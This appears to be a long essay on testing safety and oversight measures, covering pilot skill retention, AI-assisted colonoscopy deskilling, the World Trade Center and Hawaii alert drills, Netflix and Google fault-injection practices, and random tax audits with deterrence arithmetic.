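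In early experiments on typing and juggling, researchers trained themselves or a few colleagues, stopped for months or years, and then started again. They had lost some of their skill but regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it. One researcher tested his typing after 25 years and again after 50. These results support short refresher sessions over full retraining. Quick relearning helps less when someone needs the skill immediately, as when a patient's heart has stopped. In a study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

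### Hands remember better than heads

Airline pilots fly regularly, but for most of a flight the autopilot steers and a computer tracks the route. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots can still do without this help. In a simulator, 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, flew an arrival, an approach to land, and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers varied which automatic systems were on, and gave each pilot a co-pilot who would follow orders but not point out problems.

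The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both off, yet they generally held their course and altitude when flying that way. They controlled their speed less well, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds during the missed approach in one of the hand-flown conditions.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. None had been practising navigation with older radio equipment, and when they had to use it, only one got through all three phases without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio and fly to the beacon. Their errors came when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were, and decide what came next. Four failed to set the final course for the runway, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

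The researchers also created faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. In the most serious one, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, and all but one checked other instruments, but 15 still followed the false reading until the control column began to shake, the warning that the wings are about to lose lift. The standard response is to lower the nose and add power. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

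The pilots therefore noticed the fault easily and differed mainly in how well they diagnosed it. About half said that they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the others with any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Rehearsing one failure many times may help a pilot recognise it without helping them diagnose a new one.

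The study can't show by itself that these pilots had got worse, because nobody had tested them before they spent years with automation. They were also few, had volunteered, and flew without warnings they would normally have. An older experiment partly makes up for the lack of an earlier test. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots had kept their control of the aircraft well, but were noticeably worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

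Practice may not be the only remedy. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault. Following what the computer is doing may help pilots maintain their skills without switching it off. But weaker pilots may also daydream more, and 16 people are too few to tell which explanation is right. Bainbridge also pointed out that it is hard to keep anyone's attention on a machine that seldom fails.

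### Doctors who still practised every week

A more recent case, from colonoscopy, is hard to explain by disuse alone. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who had begun using such software became worse at finding adenomas without it.

Researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that they compared 795 unaided examinations from before the change with 648 from after it, all performed by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.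 The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These doctors still did perhaps around half of their examinations unaided, which is far more practice than any drill would give them. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided practice didn't prevent it. The doctors may have relied on the software to show them where to look, and kept waiting for it when it was off.

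But the study can't establish that AI caused the drop. It compared different patients in the two periods and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns that other factors might have influenced the result. The Hospitalist reports that the detection rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

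The figures there also suggest that the doctors weren't missing more of the most dangerous growths. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas rose from 0.22 to 0.28. That comes to about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods, after multiplying by the share of patients who had an adenoma. The doctors also found eight cancers after the change and six before it. So the missing adenomas were probably mostly small or early ones, though these are also worth removing.

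By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal, because doctors who used AI over a long period seemed to learn from it. The Polish study covered only a few months. Whether a machine weakens or trains its users may also depend on how they use it.

### The stairs in the World Trade Center

Fire drills can leave out much of what a real evacuation involves, as they did at the World Trade Center. After the 1993 bombing, the Port Authority, which owned the buildings, required tenants to hold a drill every six months. When aircraft hit the towers on 11 September 2001, most of the people inside had taken part in one.

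Investigators from the US standards institute, NIST, later telephoned 803 survivors. In *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) report that 66% remembered at least one drill in the previous twelve months. Of those, 93% had been told where to find the nearest stairwell. Yet 432 of the 529 who had taken part in a drill hadn't entered a stairwell during it. Just over half of the survivors had never used the stairs in either tower before that morning.

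The drills left out the stairs partly because of the law. New York's Local Law 5, adopted in 1973, barred employers and building managers from making anyone enter a stairwell during a drill. Averill and colleagues think legislators may have worried about injury liability and lost working time. People therefore practised going to a meeting point and listening to instructions. About 70% of survivors said they knew the evacuation procedure, but when asked to describe it, some said to wait in the hallway, some to walk down a few floors, and others to meet outside for a head count.

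People had trouble on the stairs, which they had not rehearsed using. Averill (2005) told a technical conference, in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, that many people needed to rest on the way down. On some floors, they also had to walk along a corridor to reach the next flight, and groups that came to one of these corridors sometimes stopped to argue about what to do. They would have known about the corridors if they had walked down once before.

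It is harder to say how many people died because of this. According to Averill, only about 118 of the roughly 2,100 occupants who died were below the floors that the aircraft hit. Most people who had a usable route down got out, even without having practised it. But the towers were less than half full that morning. In a computer simulation with 19,800 people in each tower, more than 14,000 were still inside when the buildings collapsed, including about 7,700 trapped above the impact. In a crowd that size, a few minutes of hesitation at each corridor would matter much more.

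The survey includes only people who survived, which biases all of these numbers. It can't show whether those who died had drilled less, or whether drilling saved anyone. Around 60% of the survivors who had taken part in drills found the training at least somewhat helpful, but they had no way of knowing how they would have managed without it. The safest conclusion is that the drills taught people where the stairs began but gave very few of them any practice in using the stairs.

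Chicago changed its rules after the attacks and now requires two drills a year in high-rise buildings. A drill can end once everyone has entered the stairwell and started down. Using the stairwell adds some risk of falls and takes more working time. Because no one has to make the full descent, the drills don't test occupants' stamina or the lower floors.

### When people believe the drill

Making a drill more realistic also makes it easier to mistake for an emergency. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which *The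 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls a distortion.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, later recalled being told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a third phone call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

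Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a report attached to a White House memo by Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was fake, and correctly began to alert others. Within a minute, officers at two other command centres saw that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them showed none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, and no nuclear-armed aircraft took off.

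This reassured Brown considerably. The accident had tested people who believed the attack was real, and they had looked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. An announced exercise could not have provided such good evidence. But it was only one case, at a time when nobody had particular reason to expect war. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

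NORAD prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this safeguard eliminated the possibility of the same accident. It did not address other causes, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip was blamed for two further false alerts.

The new rule makes exercises less informative. An exercise can't show how officers would react to a surprise if they know about it beforehand, and they may dismiss a real alarm that arrives during it. If the test computer stays disconnected, the exercise also doesn't show whether one command centre would pass a warning correctly to the next. A military command might accept those gaps, given what a false warning of attack could provoke, and test the connection separately with messages that no one could mistake for a missile warning.

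On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The alert came from a drill that nobody had properly announced. In April, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the US alerting system, reported that a night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency agency had decided to run a surprise drill just as the day shift was taking over. The incoming supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was meant for the outgoing shift, so the day staff had no proper supervision.

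The night supervisor phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be from the US military, and played a recorded message. It began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but in between it included the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer said that he had heard only that sentence and believed it. He chose the live alert from a menu and confirmed his choice when prompted. The system didn't require anyone else to approve the alert.

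The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no prepared message for withdrawing a false alert. Its staff had rehearsed sending warnings but had never properly rehearsed withdrawing one. The World Trade Center drills had the same weakness, though here the missing part was the veto, the ability to reverse an action taken by mistake.

Afterwards the agency required two trained officers to approve every alert or test, prepared a correction message, and required supervisors to be told about future drills. Waiting for a second approval could delay a real warning when a missile may be only about twenty minutes away. Telling supervisors makes drills only somewhat less realistic, because the officers under them can still be surprised, but the supervisors' reactions go untested.

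Threat image projection avoids this kind of damage by revealing each fake before anyone evacuates the terminal. An alert centre could avoid it with a practice console that looks exactly like the live one but can't send messages to the public. Officers could then believe the emergency was real without alarming the whole state. But they would have to do the exercise at the console, and the delivery of alerts to people's phones would still need a separate test.

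### Lifeboats that kill their crews

Lifeboat drills are hard to run safely because the equipment is dangerous even when everyone knows it is a drill. The boat hangs over the ship's side from wires hooked to its two ends. On many boats, the crew can open the hooks while they are still carrying the boat's weight, so that it can get away from a ship that is moving or in rough seas. If a hook isn't closed properly or opens too soon, one end of the boat can drop and throw people into the water from a great height.

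In 2001 the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed ten years of accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear. It counted 12 deaths and 87 injuries, all during exercises or tests. The deaths made up about 16% of all lives lost on merchant ships in its records. Experienced, qualified seafarers did or supervised the work, so inexperience was probably not the main problem. The review shows that lifeboat drills can be deadly, but not whether they kill more people than they save, because that would require knowing how many people would have died in real evacuations with untrained crews.

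The most direct safeguard is to lower the boat empty and let the crew board once it is afloat. International rules on lifeboat drills later changed to allow this. Crews who drill this way don't practise boarding at deck height or riding down the side of the ship, the parts most likely to frighten them in a real evacuation. They can rehearse boarding separately while the boat is secured, and practise steering once it is in the water.

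Another safeguard is a strap or pin that holds the boat if a hook opens too early. It makes practising the descent less dangerous, but someone has to remove it before the boat can get away, so the crew has to practise removing it at the right moment as part of the same drill.

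## Deliberate outages at Netflix and Google

A company with thousands of interchangeable servers can tolerate losing a few, so it can rehearse failures on the equipment its customers are using, unlike a lifeboat crew, whose boat may have people in it during practice. Netflix, the video streaming company, switches off running servers at random to check that the others take over. Google deliberately takes down one of its internal services because it works so well that other teams forget it can fail.

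### Switching off servers in working hours

The Netflix app relies on many small programs, called services, that each do one job, such as searching for titles or displaying ratings. A service needs a fallback for when another service doesn't respond. For instance, if Netflix can't work out personal recommendations, it can show whatever is popular. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues point out in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) that engineers have less confidence in fallbacks because they run less often than the normal code. An engineer who has the power to stop a faulty service but doubts the fallback may leave the service running for fear of what else will stop with it.

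Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down servers at random. It runs only in working hours, when engineers can repair whatever breaks. Netflix (2011) hoped that its systems would eventually recover so smoothly that nobody would notice a server failing at 3 am on a Sunday.

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, who worked for Netflix, report in *Chaos Engineering* (2017) that all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a server. They give no figures from before and after, but Chaos Monkey is a plausible explanation, because an engineer who knows it may switch off one of her servers this week has a good reason to write the fallback now.

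Netflix has to keep testing because its engineers change its code and settings hundreds of times a day, and any change could break a fallback that worked last month. Once a month, Netflix also rehearses the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud, where it rents its servers. It can't switch off Amazon's region, so it sends all of that region's customers to the other regions and checks whether they can still watch.

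### A test on one viewer in a hundred

This kind of experiment on a running system is called chaos engineering. Engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour and predict that it will stay the same despite a particular fault. They then inject the fault while limiting the damage it can do, compare the result with normal behaviour, and repair any weakness they find.

Netflix's main measure is the number of people per second who successfully start a video. The number rises and falls predictably over the day, so engineers can recognise an unusual dip. It also reflects what customers care about, whereas an overworked processor may not matter if everyone can still watch.

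Suppose the engineers want to know what happens if Netflix loses its bookmarks, the records of where each viewer stopped watching. They predict people will still be able to watch but will have to start from the beginning. Netflix's testing software picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% for comparison. It sets up a small copy of the relevant servers for each group and makes every bookmark request fail in the first group only. Both groups use a fresh copy, so the missing bookmarks should be the only difference. If the first group starts fewer videos, the fallback isn't working.

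Several rules limit the damage. The software runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, and never while Netflix is moving customers away from a troubled region. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5% of a region's traffic. The software also stops an experiment early if it is hurting too many customers. Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, which is too old for this, so a separate program sends fresh counts every second.

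These limits make the experiments less informative. If a fault stops one rare brand of television from playing anything, the total number of videos started may hardly change. Netflix could include more owners of that television in the experiment, but has been reluctant to expose them to more risk. Testing during office hours also can't show whether the engineer on call would wake up at night and know what to do.

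Some experiments have found weaknesses. In one, the software delayed a service's responses by about 900 milliseconds. The program calling that service had too long a timeout, so all its workers were soon busy waiting and it began rejecting new work. The engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout.

A test can also give false reassurance if the simulated fault doesn't resemble the real one. Netflix had found in an experiment that its system coped well when a certain service returned errors. In a later incident, all of that service's servers were missing from the directory other programs use to find them, a fault the experiment hadn't imitated. Airline pilots who practise only a few familiar failures may have a similar problem.

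Netflix first expected each team to run its own experiments, but only a few did so regularly. A central group then wrote software to choose and run them automatically. The software skipped any experiment it classified as unsafe, for example because a service had no fallback. This protected customers, but it meant that the automatic tests avoided some of the weakest parts of the system. When a test suggested a problem, someone from the central group still had to check that it was real, because false alarms would have made other teams lose trust in the group. Basiri and colleagues call this work time-consuming and tedious.

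They still prefer to experiment on the live system rather than a copy, because a copy never behaves quite like the original. Other organisations may be more cautious. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of sources on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few that discussed running experiments on live systems, although this is one of the practice's main principles.

### When Amazon rebooted Netflix's databases

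In September 2014 Amazon had to reboot just under 10% of its cloud servers to fix a security flaw. This was an unplanned test for Netflix, because some of those servers held its databases.

Databases are harder to switch off than most programs, because a replacement server also has to recover the data. By 2013 Netflix had written software that detected a failed database server and replaced it with a new one, which copied the missing data from its neighbours. Netflix then let Chaos Monkey shut down database servers too. The recovery software made mistakes at first, but over the next few months it raised fewer false alarms and came to need almost no human help.

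Amazon rebooted 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those didn't come back online. The recovery software replaced all 22 with little human help, and Netflix had no downtime that weekend. Netflix (2014) concluded that the story "would have ended much differently" if it hadn't been practising on the databases with Chaos Monkey.

That may be true, but the weekend is weak evidence for it. Netflix kept three copies of all its data, so it could lose many servers without losing the data on them. The company's chaos engineering manager told InfoQ that its database team was on high alert and had rebooted one server in advance to see what would happen (*How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes*, 2014). Amazon also staggered the reboots so that they never affected two of its zones (separate groups of data centres) at once. Barr wrote in *EC2 Maintenance Update*,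 Amazon's announcement of the work, that most customers should have no significant problems. A company that had never used Chaos Monkey might therefore have had little trouble that weekend too.

The evidence also has a selection problem, because Netflix's chaos engineering manager helped write the account and companies are more likely to publicise successes than failures. Amazon recommended Chaos Monkey to its customers in Barr's *EC2 Maintenance Update II*, but that doesn't show what would have happened without Chaos Monkey. A comparison of companies that had the same recovery software, only some of which practised using it, would be better evidence.

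The account shows that the recovery software worked on 22 real failures. Netflix had never rehearsed losing a tenth of its servers one by one over several days, so the software also handled a somewhat unfamiliar event. Months of practice probably helped by exposing the software's early faults, but nobody can tell from this weekend how much it helped.

### A service that failed too seldom

Netflix injects faults to find out whether its system survives them. Google runs planned outages of a service called Chubby to stop people from assuming that it will always be available.

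Chubby is a lock service. When several copies of a program are running but only one may be in charge, the copy that holds a lock in Chubby leads. Programs also use Chubby to store small files and find each other's addresses. Its global version has copies in places far apart, so it keeps working when one copy fails.

Google's developers tended to treat Chubby as if it never failed. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that spent tens of minutes recovering whenever Chubby merely changed its leader. Google reviewed teams' plans for using Chubby and gave them code that shielded their programs from short interruptions. But failures of the global version kept causing other services to fail, sometimes visibly to Google's users.

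The planned outages depend on Chubby's availability target, the share of time it should be working. A 90-day quarter has 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes. If the target is 99.99%, Chubby may be down for 0.01% of that time, or about 13 minutes. If real failures have taken up 4 minutes, Google can take Chubby down for most of the remaining 9. If real failures have already lasted 15 minutes, Google doesn't need a planned outage, because other teams have already seen that Chubby can fail.

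While Chubby is down, a program can't get a lock even if its request is valid. The outage therefore closely resembles an injected rejection, such as a random refusal of an AI agent's harmless action. Programs with a fallback keep running, but the others break and their owners have to fix them.

The outages also make the possibility of refusal credible. Google's *Service Level Objectives* observes that people build on the service they actually get, whatever its owner has promised. Developers can tell from a published target of 99.99% that Chubby may fail, but they can easily ignore this if it never does. A quarterly outage is harder to ignore. It also reveals a new dependency fairly soon, although nearly six months could pass if one outage came at the start of a quarter and the next at the end of the following one.

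But 13 minutes may be too short to expose some problems. A program at Netflix piled up unanswered requests until it ran out of memory, which could take longer than that. A target of 99.9% would allow Google more than two hours of downtime in a quarter, and 99.999% only about 80 seconds. The more reliable a service has to be, the less time its owner has to rehearse outages, although its users are probably the least prepared for them. Real failures can also use up the allowed downtime at a quiet hour, when few programs need Chubby, leaving no time for a more useful test.

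Google can run longer exercises on services with looser targets. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a set of servers that let engineers reach internal services from outside for testing. Google promised support for these servers only within one business day, so they could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to look. Teams still came to rely on them for important work, and a failure of a few hours caused widespread alarm.

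Now the owners of these servers send out a warning once a quarter and then block all but a few approved services for several hours. They can quickly lift the block if it causes a major problem. Afterwards they get a list of the services that shouldn't have been using the servers, and help the teams responsible move them somewhere more suitable. The warning reduces the harm, but it also lets a team stay off the list by temporarily moving its service elsewhere. An unannounced block would catch that team, but it would also disrupt teams that had made an honest mistake.

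### A simulated earthquake

Since 2006 Google has also run company-wide disaster tests, which O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* traces to role-playing exercises among Google engineers. The tests became an annual event lasting several days, in which Google breaks live systems and sometimes bars important staff from helping.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes a test in which Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a real data centre. Some teams got around the problem by moving their services to their own workstations. A real earthquake would have hit the workstations as well, so the organisers disconnected the headquarters too. The loss of the data centre had also disrupted the login system, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's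 cafés.

One system that tracked approvals for internal business kept working after Google moved it elsewhere. But nobody could approve or refuse important requests, because everyone with that authority was at the disconnected headquarters and only they could delegate it. A test of the software alone would have missed this problem.

People may look for a way round a control when they can't reach whoever is in charge of it. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for the generators but couldn't reach the usual approvers. The organisers expected the staff to use the emergency spending procedure, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead, they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card, which would have kept the generators running but bypassed the company's control over spending.

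Google also had an emergency communications plan, which told people to join a conference call. In the first test, only one person found the plan and joined. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. During another call, someone put the line on hold, so everyone heard music, and the organisers realised they needed a way to remove callers. Each test exposed a problem that the previous one could not have shown, so a single test would have given a poor idea of whether the plan worked.

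Hundreds of engineers and other staff spend several days on these tests, and some tests have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes, lists "no impact to external users" among the rules, but evidently Google can't guarantee this. The rules also put real emergencies ahead of simulated ones. They require clear labels on messages, which could have prevented the confusion in Hawaii.

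Technical staff from several teams review each test beforehand, and each test must have a plan for undoing it. During the event, experts in a command centre monitor all the tests and reverse any that go wrong. Google can try a new test in an isolated environment first, though that environment may differ from the live one in ways that matter. One advantage of a company-wide event over an ordinary outage is that the people who can repair the damage are already available.

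### Declaring failure in advance

Google reduces the damage further by exempting a service from a particular test if its team declares in advance that it would fail, since breaking it would hurt its users without revealing anything new. Services that teams expect to pass are still tested.

If a team wrongly says its service would fail, Google loses one test and may spend time on an unnecessary repair, but if the team wrongly says it would pass, the weakness stays hidden until a real disaster. The people who wrote the emergency communications plan presumably expected it to work, and the test was useful because its result didn't depend on their confidence.

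A team could still abuse the rule by declaring failure every year to avoid the disruption and never making the repair, so Google has to follow up on each declaration. Krishnan warns that tests are almost worthless if nobody fixes what they uncover. Even an honest declaration may cover only the first of several problems. Google couldn't have discovered the 40-caller limit, for example, while only one person could find the plan. A service that skips the test this year should therefore take it once its owners have made the repair.

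## Random tax audits and safety inspections

A taxpayer declaring her income has more to gain by lying than a Google team that declares in advance that its service will fail, because every pound she leaves out lowers her bill. Tax offices cannot check every return closely, so they audit some and hope that the chance of an audit keeps other taxpayers honest. Most audits target returns that look suspicious, but Britain, Denmark and the United States have also audited returns picked at random.

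Random audits exercise credibility, the part of veto capacity that fake threats and drills mostly do not test. They are also easier to evaluate than most drills, because researchers can compare people who were randomly selected with eligible people who were not.

### The audit rate at which cheating stops paying

Suppose a plumber can save £100 in tax by leaving a cash job off his return. If nobody audits him, he ends up £100 better off than if he had been honest. Call this gain *g*. If the tax office audits him, he has to pay the £100 after all, plus a penalty of £150, so he ends up £150 worse off than if he had been honest. Call this cost *F*. With an audit probability of *p*, cheating gains him on average

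(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*.

This falls to zero when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*), which here is 100/250, or 40%. If the tax office audits fewer than 40% of such returns, cheating pays on average. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, which would be 10% if the penalty were £900. Economists usually trace this reasoning to a model of tax evasion that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972.

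The calculation assumes that an audit always finds the missing job. If auditors have a hit rate of *h*, the plumber's chance of being caught is *p* × *h*, which has to reach 40%. At a hit rate of 50%, the tax office would have to audit 80% of returns, and at anything below 40%, even auditing everyone wouldn't be enough. A tax office can therefore lose its deterrent if its auditors get worse at finding missing income, even if it audits as many people as before.

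Real audit rates are far below 40%. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied the roughly nine million people in Britain who file their own tax returns. In an average year, a filer had a 2.8% chance of a targeted audit and a 0.04% chance of a random one. To deter cheating at 2.8%, *F* would have to be about 35 times *g*. The maximum penalty was 100% of the unpaid tax, so deterrence would have required a 50% chance of an audit. The random audits found that more than half of the returns were correct, although by this arithmetic nearly everyone should have cheated. Another 11% contained errors but no underpayment, and 36% underpaid.

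### Why most people pay anyway

A plumber's cash job is unusually easy to hide, much easier than a salary, which the employer also reports to the tax office. A computer can compare the employer's figure with the worker's without an audit.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Denmark. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, worked with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the others alone. The audits found very little evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Advani and colleagues compare the Danish results with the British ones:

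| Type of income | Share of income left out, Denmark | Share of income left out, Britain | Recipients found to underreport, Denmark | Recipients found to underreport, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The British figures cover only people who have to file a return, such as landlords and the self-employed, so the two countries' levels aren't directly comparable. But in both countries, people left out far more of their self-employment income. The British audits also suggest that outside reports reduce the amount people leave out more than the number of people who leave something out. Over a quarter of salaried filers underreported, but usually by a small amount.

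The chance of detection also depends on the size of the lie, since a plumber who reports almost no income is likely to attract attention. Advani and colleagues include this in a model adapted from the Danish study. Let *e* be the hidden income, *τ* the tax rate, *p*(*e*) the chance of detection, and *θ* the penalty as a multiple of the unpaid tax. On average, hiding *e* gains the taxpayer

*τe* × [1 − (1 + *θ*) × *p*(*e*)].

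He should stop when hiding one more pound would gain him nothing, which happens when

[*p*(*e*) + *e* × *p′*(*e*)] × (1 + *θ*) = 1.

Here *p′*(*e*) is how fast the chance of detection rises with each extra pound hidden. It is multiplied by *e* because each extra pound raises the risk for every pound already hidden. Suppose the plumber's penalty is still 1.5 times the unpaid tax, and the chance of detection rises by two percentage points for every £1,000 he hides. He should stop at £10,000, where the chance of detection is only 20%, half the 40% threshold from the simple calculation. A modest risk can therefore limit evasion even when it is too low to prevent it.

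The Danish researchers also tested the threat of an audit. In the second year, the tax office wrote to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of it. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves, as did having been audited the year before. Neither affected income reported by third parties, which had needed little correction.

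People may also overestimate how often audits happen. In one experiment by the economist Luigi Mittone, students in Italy guessed an audit probability about three times the real one. According to Mittone in *Dynamic Behaviours in Tax Evasion*, they also cared about who lost the money. In his basic game, 30 students decided how much tax to pay in each of 60 rounds, and they evaded in 53% of their decisions. When he shared the tax equally among the players, they evaded in 28%. Evasion was still worth almost as much to each student, because she got back only a small fraction of her own payment.

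Students in the basic game also evaded tax more than half the time, even though evading lost them money on average. The penalty was 4.5 times the unpaid tax, so evasion lost money on average if the chance of discovery was above 1/5.5, or 18%. Each audit covered the current round and the three before it, so even at the lowest audit rate, 6% a round, evaded tax had about a 22% chance of discovery. The deterrence condition is useful for seeing how penalties and hit rates affect a threat, but it predicts poorly how many people will cheat.

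### What people do after an audit

An audit may also change how someone fills in later returns. To measure this in Britain, Advani and colleagues used more than 53,000 returns from the tax years 1998/99 to 2008/09 that the tax office had randomly selected for audit, without telling people that their audits were random. The researchers compared the people selected with similar filers who could have been selected but weren't.

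The average audit found about £830 in unpaid tax. Over the next five years, the taxpayer paid about £1,230 more than she otherwise would have, 1.5 times what the audit itself recovered. The effect peaked in the second year, partly because many people had filed their next return before the audit began, and had almost disappeared by the eighth. In the published version of their study, Advani and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of an audit's total revenue to these later changes, so a tax office that judged audits only by the unpaid tax they found would do too few of them.

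Advani and colleagues think audits increase the income people later report mainly by giving the tax office information, rather than by frightening people. A pension is about the same every year, so once an auditor has seen it, the taxpayer can't easily hide it again. Last year's profit from a small business is a much poorer guide to this year's. Six years after its peak, the increase in reported pension income was still about 80% as large, while the increases in self-employment income and dividends had nearly vanished within three years. If the main cause were fear of another audit, people should be more careful about all their income, and the effect should fade at the same rate for every kind.

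The estimates for separate kinds of income are imprecise. As a check, the researchers looked at people with two kinds of income and found that the audit's effect faded faster for the less stable kind in eight of ten comparisons, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If the researchers are right, an audit works partly by updating what the overseer knows about the person being supervised, and it has to be repeated when that information goes out of date. They suggest auditing self-employed people again after about four years. However, if a tax office kept strictly to such a schedule, people could work out when they would not be audited.

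Laboratory experiments have often found the opposite effect, with people cheating more straight after an audit. Mittone noticed this in his games and called it the bomb crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a shell wouldn't land in the same place twice. But Kasper and Alm found no such effect when they compared audited players with unaudited ones. Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro found the effect even among people who updated probabilities correctly (*The bomb-crater effect of tax audits*), so a mistake about chance can't be the whole explanation.

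*Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) may explain why laboratory results differ from real life. In the basic game, players knew that audits were random and had a fixed probability. Just after an audit, they still thought another was less likely, and they paid less. In another version, the audits targeted whoever had reported least. Audited players concluded that the others had been more honest than expected, and paid more afterwards. Players in the basic game could not infer this from being audited, because the selection was random.

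Part of the drop may not be a response to audits. In these games about 65% of reports declare either everything or nothing, and someone who has just declared everything can only declare the same or less next time. When Kasper and Rablen corrected for this in the basic game, the effect of an audit changed from negative to positive. Advani and colleagues found no bomb crater effect among real taxpayers in Britain.

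Mittone also divided 30 students into two groups and concentrated the audits in the first half of the game for one group and in the second half for the other. The students who faced frequent audits early paid 111,645 lire in the first half and slightly more, 116,186 lire, in the second, when nobody audited them. The others paid 88,104 lire while there were no audits and only 89,325 once audits became frequent. The groups of students were small and so were the sums at stake, but the results suggest that a reputation for checking can last after the checks stop, and that an overseer who has let it lapse may need more than a few audits to restore it.

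### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds nothing could also weaken the threat. In *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) matched 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 returns had gone through ordinary, mostly targeted audits with similar people who hadn't been audited. Taxpayers who had to pay more after the audit reported 64% more income than their matches the next year and 44% more after three years. Those the auditors cleared reported about 15% less the next year and 21% less after three years.

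Some of the cleared taxpayers had presumably cheated and found that an auditor could miss it. Others may have been honest and resented the intrusion. The first group would be a serious problem for any overseer, because people under supervision would learn from a missed fault what they can get away with.

The drop may not be real, however. In the British data, people whose returns were correct reported about the same as before. Advani and colleagues compared people whom auditors had cleared with others whom auditors would clear in a later year, so both groups had the same audit result. The American study matched people on their tax returns and risk scores, but nobody could know which of the unaudited matches an auditor would have cleared, so the two groups might have reported different amounts anyway. The British comparison is more convincing for random audits, though people may react differently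 when an auditor has picked them out as suspicious.

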